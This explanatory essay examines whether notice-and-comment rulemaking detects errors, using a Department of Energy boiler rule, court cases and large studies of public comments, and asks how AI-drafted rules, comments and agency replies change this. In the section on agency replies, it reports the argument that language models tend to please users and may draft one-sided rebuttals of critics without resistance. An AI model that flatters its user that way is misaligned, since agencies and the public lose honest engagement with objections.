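# Can public consultation still detect errors when AI writes both drafts and comments?

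## How notice-and-comment works and what it means to detect an error

In a public consultation, a government publishes a draft rule or policy and invites people outside government to comment on it before it takes effect. One reason to do this is that outsiders are well placed to notice officials' mistakes. For example, a manufacturer knows how its boilers run, and a tax lawyer can guess how an auditor will read a clause. In the United States, the procedure is called notice-and-comment. It is based on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, and federal agencies ordinarily use it for rules that bind the public, on subjects from air pollution to income tax.

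Agencies have begun to draft rules with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Members of the public use them to write comments, and some officials are trying them out for reading those comments. Whether outsiders can still catch mistakes depends on how the procedure works and on the kind of mistake.

### One rule, from proposal to court

In March 2016 the US Department of Energy proposed stricter efficiency standards for commercial packaged boilers, the large units that heat schools, hotels, hospitals and apartment buildings. The rule went to court twice, so its paper trail is unusually easy to follow. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, went through the comments and the department's answers one at a time in the first of its two opinions, *American Public Gas Association v. United States Department of Energy* (2022).

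The statute allowed the department to set a stricter standard than the engineering profession's own only if it had "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so would save significant energy, was technologically feasible and was economically justified. To test the economics, the department compared the life-cycle cost of boilers (the purchase price plus the discounted cost of fuel, maintenance and repair) with and without the new standard. It took a sample of buildings from two national surveys and ran 10,000 trials. In each trial it assigned a boiler to a building at random, so if 30 per cent of listed models had a certain efficiency, the building had a 30 per cent chance of getting one with that efficiency. It assumed that a heated square foot needs 30 British thermal units an hour on average, that a boiler lasts 24.8 years, and that fuel prices would follow a government forecast.

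Outsiders could check all this because an agency must disclose the scientific data behind a proposal. This requirement is called the *Portland Cement* doctrine, which Levin (2025), in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, traces to a 1973 case. Without disclosure, a comment period would do little to help catch mistakes in an agency's calculations.

Anyone may then comment, usually through regulations.gov, and the agency keeps the proposal, the comments and the final rule in a public file called the docket. The number of comments varies widely. For *Tax Regulations* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, selected ten proposed tax rules at random. One had 11,050 comments, and four had five or fewer. The median comment period was 61.5 days.

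Commenters on the boiler proposal raised four objections that later mattered in court. They argued that buyers of large boilers are mostly businesses that weigh costs rather than pick at random. They also argued that big fuel customers negotiate discounts, so average prices overstate what those customers would save. A consultant for the manufacturers' association noticed that, in the department's analysis, boilers burned for implausibly long hours and small boilers burned longer than large ones of the same type. Manufacturers also doubted that a list of models on sale was a good guide to which models people buy.

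The department published its final rule in January 2020, almost four years after the proposal, and made no substantive changes on these points. Its answer about the list of models was good, because it had actual shipment figures for two of the eight boiler categories and they closely matched the list. Its other answers were weak. On random assignment, it replied that a better model would need data it did not have. It acknowledged the consultant's comments twice without responding to them, and wrote that it had "high confidence" in its estimates of how much heat buildings need.

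In January 2022 the court sent the rule back and gave the department 90 days to deal with the problems. That April the Department of Energy (2022) published a supplement with separate sections on random assignment, fuel prices and burning hours, and the challengers sued again. In *American Public Gas Association v. United States Department of Energy* (2023), the D.C. Circuit accepted the new answer on fuel prices but not the rest. The department had defended random assignment with new studies and datasets that nobody had had a chance to comment on, and its lawyer conceded at the hearing that it still had not explained the figure of 30 British thermal units. The court struck down the rule in July 2023, more than seven years after the proposal.

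Many rules skip these steps. The Act has exemptions for military and foreign affairs, for grants and benefits, and for cases where an agency finds "good cause" to skip the procedure, which courts have treated as an exception for emergencies. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, argue that the current administration has stretched all of these. They cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, in which agencies skipped notice and comment for about 31 per cent of the final rules they issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025. Sometimes an agency puts an "interim final rule" into force first and takes comments afterwards. Outsiders can still report errors then, but the agency may never address them. In another count the paper cites, agencies had not finalised about 60 per cent of the interim rules they had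 published since the early 1990s.

### The duty to answer, and what judges ask

The boiler rule fell largely because the department had not properly answered some comments. The Act does not quite spell out this duty to answer. It requires an agency to consider comments and publish a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose. By the 1970s courts had concluded that an agency that leaves vital questions unanswered is not reasoning properly. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court described responding to significant comments as a separate procedural duty, though only in passing and without explanation. Levin still thinks the duty is secure, because administrative lawyers had long since made it part of their routine.

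A comment is significant if it raises a point that, if true, could require a change in the rule. Agencies don't have to answer comments that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long advocacy document. They also don't have to accept a significant comment, but they must show that they considered the point and give a reasoned explanation for what they did, as the administrative lawyer Reeve Bull said in the Federal News Network interview *Agencies are looking for effective ways to deal with mass comments*.

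Judges disagree about which comments an agency must answer. When the Treasury wrote rules on tax deductions for conservation easements (agreements in which a landowner gives up the right to develop land), the New York Land Conservancy warned that a clause on dividing the proceeds if an easement ended might deter donors. One appeals court held that the Treasury's answer was too cursory, while another held that the warning was too general to need one. The Supreme Court split five to four over a similar question in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). The Environmental Protection Agency had designed an air-pollution plan for 23 states, but legal disputes left only roughly half of them in the plan. The majority halted it because the agency had not given a reasoned reply to the objection that the plan would no longer be cost-effective with fewer states. Justice Barrett, dissenting, found only one comment in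 a voluminous docket that had raised the point, and thought even that one was ambiguous. If a single comment can stop a national rule, agencies have good reason to read closely. Well-funded groups also have a reason to submit as much as they can, which Levin lists among the drawbacks of the duty to respond.

Shedd and Cole (2025), in *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action*, explain that a court may ask whether an agency stayed within the authority Congress gave it, whether its discretionary choices were reasonable and adequately explained, and whether it followed the required procedure. To test reasonableness, judges apply the "arbitrary and capricious" standard. They examine the record to see whether the agency reasoned its way to its decision, not whether they would have decided the same way. An agency fails if it ignored an important aspect of the problem or did not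 engage with the arguments put to it. The D.C. Circuit struck down the boiler rule because the department had not properly supported its claim that random assignment gave the right answer; the court never found that the answer was wrong.

A challenger also has to show a concrete injury to bring such a case, and one expert GAO interviewed worried about how this affects tax rules. People whose tax bills go up can sue, but a mistake that lets taxpayers pay too little generally leaves nobody with the right to sue.

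Because judges look for reasons, the number of comments carries almost no legal weight. Tax officials told GAO that their obligations are the same however many comments arrive. But an agency can lose in court if it fails to explain its decision or answer reasoned objections. In January 2019 the price of a "Forever" stamp rose by five cents, and Douglas Carlson, a member of the public without a lawyer, challenged the increase. Judge Rao (2019), writing for the court, agreed with him that the Postal Regulatory Commission had neither adequately explained the increase nor responded to comments that questioned it under the factors in the postal statute. The court threw out the commission's order on first-class prices, according to Justia's summary of *Carlson v. Postal Regulatory Commission* (2019).

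In the United Kingdom, no general statute requires ministers to consult on new rules; the duty comes from a particular Act, a promise or an established practice. Once a public body does consult, judges apply the four Gunning principles, which come from a 1985 case about schools in the London borough of Brent. The body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow adequate time, and take the responses conscientiously into account. The UK Supreme Court endorsed these principles in *Moseley v Haringey* (2014), in which a council had asked residents about cutting council tax relief without telling them what alternatives it had rejected. A British authority does not ordinarily have to answer every significant point in writing, so it is harder to go to court over an ignored objection than in the United States. But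 US law has no real counterpart to the requirement to consult early, and US agencies often publish a rule for comment when it is close to finished.

### What counts as an error

An error is a mistake in a draft that someone can demonstrate with evidence or law. It helps to distinguish four overlapping kinds of error, based on what a person needs to notice them.

Slips and false citations take the least information to detect. Anyone with the draft, a calculator and a library can find a wrong cross-reference, a misplaced decimal, or a footnote to a study that does not exist or that found something else. The boiler rule contains a harmless slip, "problems that this standards address", but a slip in an emission limit could do real damage.

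To catch a mistake of law, a reader also has to know the statute and the cases. The final boiler rule contained such a mistake. Some commenters had doubted that the department's evidence was clear and convincing, and the department replied that the statute did not require such evidence for this type of rule. It later gave up that position in court, but the rule survived because the department had also said that its evidence would meet the higher standard. The 2016 proposal had stated the law correctly. The mistake first appeared in the department's reply to the comments, long after the comment period had ended, so nobody could have reported it in time.

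Mistakes of fact or modelling are harder to see, since each line of the draft may look sensible on its own. One example is the department's random assignment of boilers to buildings. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 per cent of boiler models are efficient and that the new standard allows only those. A hotel that runs its boiler all winter would buy an efficient one without any rule, so the rule saves it nothing. Yet in seven trials out of ten the department assigns the hotel an inefficient boiler without the standard, then records a saving when the standard replaces it. For a rarely heated hall, the cheaper, inefficient boiler is the better buy, so the rule costs its owner money. But in three trials out of ten the department has already assigned the hall an efficient boiler, so it records no loss. Both distortions make the rule look better than it is. Evidence can settle whether real buyers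 choose badly, as the department maintained in its 2022 supplement, and the distortions shrink if they do.

Other consequences are known only to the people they affect. A hospital's gas price, for example, is in its contract with the supplier. The department looked for data on the lower prices that large customers might pay and found none, and even a careful reader could not have found them in the draft. The land conservancy's warning about reluctant donors also drew on inside knowledge. Such knowledge can be wrong or incomplete. The complaint about fuel discounts failed because the department explained that its price data already covered all utility customers, discounts included. It was still a significant comment because it would have mattered if true. People with inside knowledge may also prefer to keep it to themselves. The D.C. Circuit noted that the boiler manufacturers' association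 had shipment figures for every relevant category and refused to share them, while manufacturers were complaining about the department's substitute.

Much of what people write to agencies expresses disagreement about values rather than pointing out errors. One commenter may think government has no business telling hotels which boilers to buy, while another thinks the standard is too weak given climate change. Both disagree with the department about what matters, and no dataset will show either of them to be mistaken. An agency may still have to answer them, for instance if they propose a workable alternative, because the duty to respond covers more than errors. Some questions involve both facts and values. How heavily to discount fuel savings twenty years away depends partly on interest rates and partly on how much the future should count.

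### Finding, reading, correcting

For consultation to remove an error, someone outside has to find it and say so, the agency has to read the comment and take it in, and the agency has to correct the draft. The chance that all of this happens is a product:

P(corrected) = P(found) × P(read, if found) × P(corrected, if read)

Suppose outsiders find 90% of errors, staff read and understand 90% of the resulting comments, and the agency acts on 10% of those. The agency then corrects about 8% of the errors. If outsiders found every error, it would correct 9%.

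The American Bar Association's administrative law section once told Congress, in a letter that Levin quotes, that rulemaking is "to a large extent self-regulating", because the people a rule affects have every incentive to raise the issues that need attention. If so, they should find the errors in a draft. That is plausible for a rule on boilers, which a whole industry watches. It is less plausible for one of the ten tax rules in the GAO sample, a 2019 proposal on how to value company vehicles, which drew no comments, so nobody used the docket to report any mistake it may have contained.

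An agency can fail to read comments for mundane reasons. *Rulemaking*, a chapter reviewing a year of court decisions, mentions an agency that lost four commenters' submissions, did not list them in the docket and never responded to them. The court called this an error but held it harmless.

The boiler rule is a case where the department failed to correct an error. The consultant found the odd burning hours and the department acknowledged the comments, but it kept the assumption about heat. Court review is the last check in such cases, but here it came years late and left no rule in place instead of a better one.

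Consultation has purposes besides catching errors. One is legitimacy, since people who lose out under a rule can see that officials heard their case and gave reasons. Officials may also want to gauge opinion, although the people who write in are rarely a fair sample of the public. Lawyers use comments to build a record for court, and some of the experts who spoke to GAO complained that comments can serve to preserve arguments for a lawsuit instead of telling the agency anything useful about the rule. A consultation can serve one purpose well and another badly. The boiler consultation did not fix the draft, but it gave challengers the record they used to overturn the rule. An agency could just as easily correct a formula because of one engineer's letter while thousands of other commenters remain convinced that nobody listened to them.

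## Four views on what AI does to consultation

Most people who write about AI and rulemaking agree on how notice-and-comment is meant to work but disagree about what AI will do to it. One camp expects consultation to survive, because the law already disregards who wrote a comment and how many others agree with it. Another fears that agencies will keep publishing replies to comments that no one at the agency has thought about. Optimists hope AI will bring in people who have lacked the means to take part. Critics writing before chatbots existed thought consultation already worked so badly that there was little left to lose. Several writers hold parts of more than one view.

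### One good comment is enough

The argument that consultation will survive starts with the duty to answer significant comments. A comment's significance doesn't depend on how many people sent it or what software they used. Lawyers at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, told GAO in February 2026 that they must consider and address every unique comment, "whether generated by AI or not". In Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, Bridget Dooling and Mark Febrizio point out that the Administrative Procedure Act requires only that a "person" submit the comment, and a person can submit text a chatbot drafted.

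The laws behind most rules also do not require agencies to weigh public opinion, and often do not allow it, as Dooling and Febrizio note. Ten thousand fake letters therefore cannot outweigh one engineer's letter by number alone. To do harm, they would have to mislead officials with false evidence or be so numerous that nobody reads the engineer's letter.

Balla and colleagues (2022), in *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, thought neither danger was a crisis. In 2020 they interviewed staff at four agencies, including the Federal Communications Commission, which had received almost 22 million comments on its net neutrality proposal, millions of them under false names. They concluded that such comments do not generally undermine the procedure, and they knew of no evidence of widespread harm to the substance of rules. They still recommended countermeasures, mainly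 to save agencies money and trouble. The study behind their article also found that comments under false names were less likely to mislead an agency than one might expect, because of how agencies evaluate comments. In Dooling and Febrizio's experience, staff try to verify a comment's claims before relying on them.

Regulations.gov also has some barriers against a flood of comments. Its web form has a test to keep out bots, and anyone sending comments in bulk through its programming interface may submit at most 500 an hour. But a sender who submitted at that rate around the clock could still file 720,000 comments in a 60-day comment period, unless the agency that runs the interface noticed and revoked access.

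Officials who have dealt with large dockets tend to be calm about them. A 2023 tax proposal on digital assets drew almost 45,000 comments, some from people who said they had used AI. Tax officials told GAO that they had enough staff to cope and that the volume did not substantially change their timetable. GAO recommended written procedures for mass and AI-written comments, but the Treasury disagreed, saying it had extensive experience with mass comments and deliberately kept its guidelines loose. GAO answered that the tax agency's manual has no specific guidance on the subject.

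This is a good argument about what agencies must do, and *Ohio v. EPA* showed that they also have a practical reason to do it. Whether staff can find the engineer's letter among the other comments is a separate question. Balla and colleagues did their interviews two years before ChatGPT appeared, and said only that there was no crisis "at this time". Dooling and Febrizio wrote *Robotic rulemaking*, and one of them had worked on the study behind Balla and colleagues' article. They now think generative AI undermines the study's reassuring finding about false names, because it can produce fake comments that seem to offer evidence and not just opinion.

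### Replies that nobody had to think about

In *Ticking the Boxes*, Tara Aida (2026) is less worried about the comments than about the replies. She argues that the duty to reply improved rules through its effect on the officials who wrote the replies.

She starts from the premise that explaining a position to someone who disagrees tends to expose its flaws, much as teachers get stuck halfway through explaining a concept they thought they understood. An official who has to reply to a hostile comment may notice that the comment is right. Until recently, nobody could write a competent reply without doing much of this work, so a written reply was a fair sign that someone had engaged with the objection. Language models can now read, summarise and draft with little human effort, so an agency can produce the reply without that engagement.

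Aida describes a hypothetical case in which the US Department of Housing and Urban Development uses AI to draft a proposal revoking a housing rule, analyse all the comments, and write the final notice with its replies. An official checks each draft. From outside, the procedure might look better than usual because the department could answer more people individually. But officials may not have read even the best comments in full, investigated any of them, or discussed any with a colleague. A better model would write more convincing replies, making it harder for outsiders to tell that no official had engaged with the comments.

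An agency that wanted to ignore its critics could go further and tell the model to "rebut and reject all critical comments". Managers have always been able to give that order to a junior official, but the official might develop qualms while writing. Aida argues that a model has neither the wider understanding of the rule nor the moral sense to resist. Because models also tend to please their users, a model may write a more closed-minded draft than a person would, even from a neutral prompt. If commenters also use AI, consultation could become machines "speaking" to other machines.

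She also sees a problem for people who already think the procedure is too slow and want Congress or the courts to cut it back so that agencies have time for more useful work. If AI makes compliance nearly effortless, their argument weakens, and the procedure stays in place with even less benefit than before.

Eli Nachmany made a similar case during the Biden administration in *Artificial Intelligence, Modernizing Regulatory Review, and the Duty to Respond*. He imagines an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that feeds every comment to a model, asks for the best arguments for changing nothing, skims the result for glaring errors and publishes it. The best counterargument, he thinks, is that a human still approved the text. He answers it by quoting Dooling, who said in a podcast that "the writing is the thinking". She meant that people make many of the decisions in a rule while drafting it,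 long before the head of the agency signs it. Nachmany does not object to using AI to sort and summarise comments from mass campaigns. He worries that a judge, who sees only the record, could not be sure that anyone had considered the comments.

It is unclear how much human review would be enough, but some plans have required very little. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis (2026) cite a proposal from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, that allowed a person 12 minutes to review an AI-generated plan for deregulation. They argue that an agency that rubber-stamps a model's choice has abandoned its duty to deliberate and explain. In *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, a news item from the Society of Environmental Journalists, former federal officials also warn that courts may overturn rules made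 with AI. The advocacy group Public Citizen would rather agencies did not use AI in rulemaking at all. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the group, Skerry (2026) cites Aida and argues that properly checking an AI-built record, including for omissions, would probably take longer than having experts build it.

Aida's argument is weakest on how much officials learn by writing replies. She calls the benefit plausible but cites no study that measures it. The boiler rule is a discouraging example, because the Energy Department published its empty replies to the consultant almost three years before ChatGPT came out. Aida responds to such examples that writing a defence at least creates a chance of second thoughts, which a ready-made draft removes. That seems right, but the size of that chance matters a great deal. What the agency wants also matters, because the same model that can rebut every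 critic can look for the best objection in the docket if someone asks it to.

Dooling and Febrizio describe another way for the procedure to become empty, in which agencies that are willing to listen lose the ability to do so. Agencies now handle mass campaigns with software that groups similarly worded comments, so that staff need not read the same letter thousands of times. If the organisers have a chatbot rephrase the letter for every supporter, the grouping works less well and staff face thousands of comments that look distinct. Tax officials told GAO they have already noticed AI writing a different comment for each person, even when everyone is making the same point. Advocates who only want to delay a rule might vary the wording deliberately.

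Fakes could do more lasting damage by making officials suspicious of everyone. If an agency receives 100 detailed technical comments and half are sound, checking each one is a reasonable use of staff time. If 4,900 equally polished fakes arrive as well, only one comment in a hundred is sound, and staff spend nearly all their time on worthless ones. Economists call this a pooling equilibrium, in which people treat good and bad alike because they look alike. Dooling and Febrizio worried that agencies would then discount every comment, including the sound ones. They didn't regard this as inevitable, since the law does not let an agency dismiss all its comments. Writing in ChatGPT's first months, they suggested that agencies could use language models to group comments by content. Tools of that kind are central to the optimists' case.

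### Help for people who could not take part

Nicholas Caputo, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the current procedure already shuts out most of the people who might notice a mistake. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), he points to a recent revision of the air-quality standard for fine particles. The EPA took three years to change one number, had to process 700,000 comments, and wrote a 200-page explanation that few of the people who breathe the air could have followed.

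Caputo traces this back to 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railways. Government needed experts for complicated technology, but courts, Congress and the public could not follow the experts' reasoning. Over three historical "settlements" (the expert commission, the Administrative Procedure Act, and the courts' later deference to agencies), overseers came to rely on checking procedure because they could not easily judge whether an agency was right. They checked whether it had kept a record, given reasons and answered objections. The procedures then piled up until they were hard to understand too. Caputo hopes that AI can make understanding itself easier, which would allow a fourth settlement.

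For consultation he proposes three layers of software:

- The agency publishes a plain-language explanation of its proposal, with a chatbot that answers questions about a reader's own situation and cites the underlying documents.
- A second tool helps people write comments. It asks how the rule affects them, what they dispute, what evidence they have and what they would prefer, and it then helps them put this in terms the agency has to address. If someone has no relevant objection, the tool can help them see that.
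- A third tool groups the comments by the issue they raise, which gives the agency a map of objections to answer one by one. Form letters count as a sign of how much people care, without counting as separate pieces of technical evidence.

The second layer can help most with errors that only the affected people can see. The manager of a small hospital may know why the government's fuel prices are wrong for her building but not realise that an agency must respond to that kind of fact. Dooling and Febrizio see some of the same promise. They give the example of someone who supports a rule on fireworks because fireworks can be traumatic for small children and pets, and who uses a chatbot to turn that into an organised comment. They say personal stories sometimes alert agencies to problems the agencies had not anticipated.

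Some of the people who would use the third layer are hopeful too. In a talk based on 26 interviews with state and federal agency staff, Erickson (2026) reported that the staff hope AI will save time, reduce errors and bias, and help them take better account of what the public thinks. They also had ethical and technical concerns.

Because agencies would rely more heavily on AI, Caputo would change the law to constrain its use. An agency would have to compile a "Model and System Dossier", a public file on what its AI system is for, how the agency tested it and how it has changed. An update large enough to alter outcomes would require notice and an explanation. Judges would defer to an agency because it had properly audited its system, rather than because of its expertise.

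Caputo identifies four risks. An agency that controls the chatbot could use it to emphasise the benefits of its proposal and downplay the costs, so he would require it to present credible alternatives with the best arguments for them. Outsiders could flood the docket with synthetic comments, which he would counter by checking that commenters are real people. The companies that supply the software could gain power over the agencies. Rich organisations will also buy better AI than everyone else, but he replies that they already dominate consultation, so ordinary people may have more to gain from the same technology.

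Caputo wants the chatbot's explanations based on the agency's record. This makes sense as a guard against invention, but even a chatbot that reported the record accurately would repeat its mistakes. In the boiler case, it would have given a hotel owner the mistaken figure of 30 British thermal units an hour per heated square foot, with a correct citation. The owner would still have to know enough to object, though she might at least learn about the figure.

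Help with writing also does little for someone who has nothing to add. When Dooling and Febrizio asked ChatGPT to object to a Labor Department proposal, it produced several paragraphs much like those in a mass campaign, and when they asked it to support the proposal, it readily did. Caputo proposes a tool meant to do better by asking people for facts, but its value depends on whether they have any to give.

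### Too late and too crowded before AI arrived

Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, was sceptical of consultation long before AI could write comments. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) argued that well-funded parties can gain control of a rule by swamping everybody else with information, which she called information capture. Unlike the older idea of regulatory capture, it does not require officials to be corrupt or even sympathetic to industry, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

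In her view, the problem arises because nothing makes participants filter what they send. An appeal court limits the length of a brief and even its type size, but an agency has to consider everything it receives. Court decisions also encourage excess. A party can generally sue only over objections that someone raised during the comment period. Judges give little weight to general complaints, but they may overturn a rule if the agency overlooked a specific one. A prudent lawyer therefore raises every imaginable point and attaches supporting documents. The agency also expects to be sued, so it writes longer and more technical rules to protect itself.

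Each round makes the argument more expensive to follow. Groups that depend on donations begin to drop out, partly because a dispute about how to measure emissions is hard to explain to donors. Once these groups have gone, nobody is left to test industry's claims.

Wagner also complains that public comment can come after a rule is mostly settled. If a final rule departs too far from the proposal, the agency may have to hold another round of comments. This gives it good reason to publish a nearly finished proposal and to negotiate beforehand with the people most likely to sue. It usually does not have to keep a public record of those talks. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA whom Wagner quotes, compared notice-and-comment to Japanese Kabuki theatre, a stylised display of something that really happens elsewhere.

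In a preliminary study of EPA rules on hazardous air pollutants, she and two colleagues counted an average of 153 recorded contacts with industry per rule before the proposal came out, against 0.7 with public interest groups. Industry also sent more than 76 per cent of the comments, while public interest groups, together with state and local regulators, averaged 5 per cent. The study covered only one area of regulation at one agency, a technical area where she expected the problem to be bad.

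Early talks with industry catch mistakes. One EPA official, in an interview that Wagner quotes, said that without them the agency would be "writing rules that are ridiculous", because it did not fully understand what it was regulating. But companies have little reason to report a mistake that helps them, so by the time the public sees a proposal, errors that hurt industry are more likely to have been corrected than errors that help it. A weakness that favours industry, such as a method of measuring emissions with a wide margin of error, can remain in a passage that an outside group lacks the resources to decipher. Murphy (2014), who draws on Wagner, wanted public interest groups to get information before an agency's choices "crystallize", and thought that the imbalance of resources had no realistic cure.

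Wagner's article does not discuss language models, and it is unclear how her argument applies to them. AI makes it easier to overload a docket, but it also makes it easier for a small charity to read one. Caputo cites Wagner and accepts much of her diagnosis. His software should help small groups if they miss errors mainly because reading takes too much work. But if the agency has made up its mind before it publishes, a better comment will still come too late to change the decision.

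Aida doubts that agencies are as committed as this suggests. She cites the "logical outgrowth" test, which courts use to decide whether a final rule differs so much from the proposal that it needs another round of comments. Courts would hardly need such a test if agencies never changed anything. Wagner sees the threat of another round as a reason for agencies to avoid changes. They could both be right if agencies willingly make small corrections but resist any that would require new comments. An error in a single figure would then be much easier to fix than one in the basic design of a rule.

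### The questions of fact

Part of this disagreement is about what consultation is for, and evidence won't settle that. Much of the rest depends on four factual questions.

If comments rarely found errors before AI, or agencies rarely corrected them, Wagner's pessimism is justified and AI can do little to make consultation worse. Aida's argument and the claim that one good comment is enough both assume that consultation worked at least some of the time before AI.

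A large volume of comments could bury the good ones. Balla and colleagues found no sign of widespread harm from the campaigns of their day, but those campaigns consisted largely of identical or nearly identical letters. Dooling and Febrizio worry about letters that make the same point in different words.

Caputo's hopes depend partly on whether AI-written comments catch the errors in AI-written drafts. Agencies have begun to draft with AI, and the Transportation Department has announced plans to write rules with Google's Gemini. A commenter's model might find errors that no person would have the patience to look for. Or it might make the same mistake as the agency's model, in which case a docket could fill with fluent comments that all miss it.

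Consultation corrects errors only if agencies read the comments they receive and act on them. If AI doubled the share of errors that outsiders find but halved the share of the resulting comments that officials read and act on, agencies would correct no more errors than before.

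## Did comments find errors before AI wrote them?

The large studies of public comments counted things that software can recognise in a document, such as a reply to a comment, a requirement that changed between proposal and final rule, or a phrase that appears both in a comment and in the rule. These counts give a rough idea of how often consultation changes anything, but the studies did not count errors, so finding out whether consultation corrects mistakes requires looking at individual rules.

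### Forty-two million comments

In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments, 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final rules from 44 federal agencies, covering 2016 to 2026. They treat the comments as human-written, although chatbots probably helped write some of those filed after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

The researchers first used language models to extract each provision in a rule (an instruction, such as a duty to report something), each separate claim in a comment, and each reply that an agency printed in a final rule. To keep mass campaigns from dominating the results, they grouped near-identical comments and took claims from one comment in each group. They then linked claims to the provisions they discuss and the final text they may have influenced, and replies to the comments they answer. With 13.6 million claims, having a good model compare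 every possible pair would have cost far too much, so a fast program picked out passages with similar meanings, a second program scored these candidates, and a language model judged the ones that scored above a low threshold.

The best check on this came from the Federal Communications Commission's net neutrality docket. Unusually, the commission cited individual comments by number in its replies, so an earlier researcher could recover about 1,200 links between comments and replies. The DOCKET software found 88 per cent of those links. People also checked 50 labels from each of eleven steps in the process and agreed with about 95 per cent of them.

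The matching is much less reliable at some agencies. The second program scored below 0.1 at six of them, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false matches. These include the Department of Energy, which wrote the boiler rule, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets fuel-economy standards for cars. The researchers had at most 25 confirmed matches to test it on at each of the six.

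Spangher and colleagues could link about 18 per cent of all comments to an agency reply. When they counted each group of near-identical comments once, the share was between 27 and 87 per cent, depending on the agency. Agencies agreed with 25 per cent of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11 per cent, and disagreed with 35 per cent. In most of the remaining replies, agencies acknowledged the comment without agreeing or disagreeing, or their position was unclear.

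The researchers also looked for commenters' own words in the final rules. When agencies modified a provision, they took wording directly from 10.8 per cent of the comments on it and responded to the substance of another 11.8 per cent in their own words. For provisions the agencies added, the figures were 26 and 32 per cent.

These percentages leave out comments on provisions that agencies kept unchanged, and modified provisions are rare, so the figures don't show that agencies adopt between a tenth and a quarter of what people send them. In the 6,954 rulemakings with both a proposal and a final rule, agencies kept about 80,000 provisions unchanged, dropped about 70,000 and modified only about 12,000. The labels also slightly overcount direct borrowing. In a blind check of a small sample, people confirmed 80 per cent of the labelled cases. If that rate holds across the dataset, the true figures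 are nearer 9 and 21 per cent.

Some comments clearly change rules. Agencies used the wording of 74 per cent of the comments they agreed with and of under 3 per cent of those they rejected. Shared wording can be a coincidence, for instance when a commenter and an agency both copy the statute, but the difference between those rates means coincidence probably doesn't explain most of it.

### Why other counts look worse

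*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Love found that roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change in the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially comments from well-resourced groups. Love thinks agencies do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

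The two results are closer than they look. In DOCKET, agencies agreed at least partly with 36 per cent of the comments they answered and did not agree with the rest. Love started with comments that an agency had cited and checked whether the rule changed, whereas the figures of 10.8 and 26 per cent are the shares of changed or new text that contained a commenter's words. A reply without a change is not always a failure, because the agency may be citing a supporter or may have repaired its explanation and left the rule alone. Sometimes the commenter is wrong, as with the complaint about fuel discounts in the boiler case.

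*When Will They Listen?*, an older study from the Mercatus Center, counted issues instead of comments. On rules with a large economic impact, agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues that commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer language, and significantly less often when the comment was about substance.

In *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, Leahey compared 954 pairs of proposed and final rules, one obligation at a time, without examining the comments. An obligation is a single command or permission, such as "the operator must inspect the equipment". Of the proposed obligations, 32 per cent survived in recognisable form. About 13,700 disappeared and only about 2,050 reappeared in modified form, while the final rules contained about 6,700 obligations with no counterpart in the proposal.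 Leahey concludes that the procedure works more like a filter than like line-by-line editing.

Much of that turnover may come from how the software compares sentences. Leahey's program compares grammatical structure (who must do what to what), so, as he acknowledges, an agency that keeps a requirement but rewrites the sentence can appear to have deleted it. Researchers who matched text by meaning found far fewer deletions. One of these studies, *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026), covers only the EPA.

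| Study | Rules compared | Basis for matching | Proposed obligations with no match in the final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leahey | 954 pairs, many agencies | Grammatical structure | Up to 68% |
| Spangher and colleagues | 6,954 rulemakings, 44 agencies | Meaning, as judged by a language model | 43% |
| Fan and Yao | 29 EPA rulemakings | Similarity of meaning, with a low threshold | Under 2% |

The samples also differ, but the range is so wide that none of the figures reliably measures how much agencies rewrite their proposals.

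Even a perfect count of changes would not be enough to establish what prompted them, because agencies also revise proposals after White House review, threats of lawsuits or second thoughts among their own staff. Fan and Yao tried to address this by matching 70,075 comments to particular obligations in EPA rules. They found comments on only 684 of the 12,243 proposed obligations, or under 6 per cent, yet the EPA revised slightly more than half of all the proposed obligations. Most of the revised obligations therefore had no matching comment.

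The EPA revised 69 per cent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5 per cent of the others. But when Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Rules that attract a lot of comment may change more for other reasons.

The figure of under 6 per cent is probably too low. More than half of the comments sent to the EPA consist only of an attachment, often from an organisation, and Fan and Yao could include only a sample of these. Spangher and colleagues found that commenters addressed 46 per cent of the provisions in 558 rulemakings chosen for a test of AI models, though they had excluded rules with almost no relevant comments. Even on the higher figure, about half of a rule draws no specific comment, and an error there is likely to go unreported. Provisions that do draw comments receive a median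 of two, so catching a mistake may depend on one or two people.

### Who brings the evidence

Spangher and colleagues dispute the common belief that comment periods are swamped with low-quality submissions. A language model classed 30 per cent of the comments as technical, because they addressed specific provisions, cited statutes or showed similar knowledge. Nearly one in ten comments from individuals met that test.

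A comment can be technical in this sense without finding anything wrong. The researchers also sorted claims by their main concern, and the category "evidence and methods" is closer to finding errors. It accounted for about 15 per cent of claims from industry and 14 per cent from expert organisations, but only 3 per cent from advocacy groups and 0.2 per cent from individuals. The categories are rough, since an objection that an agency has underestimated pollution might count as environmental. Still, if challenges to an agency's methods come mainly from industry, fewer people are looking for the errors that help industry, as Wagner feared.

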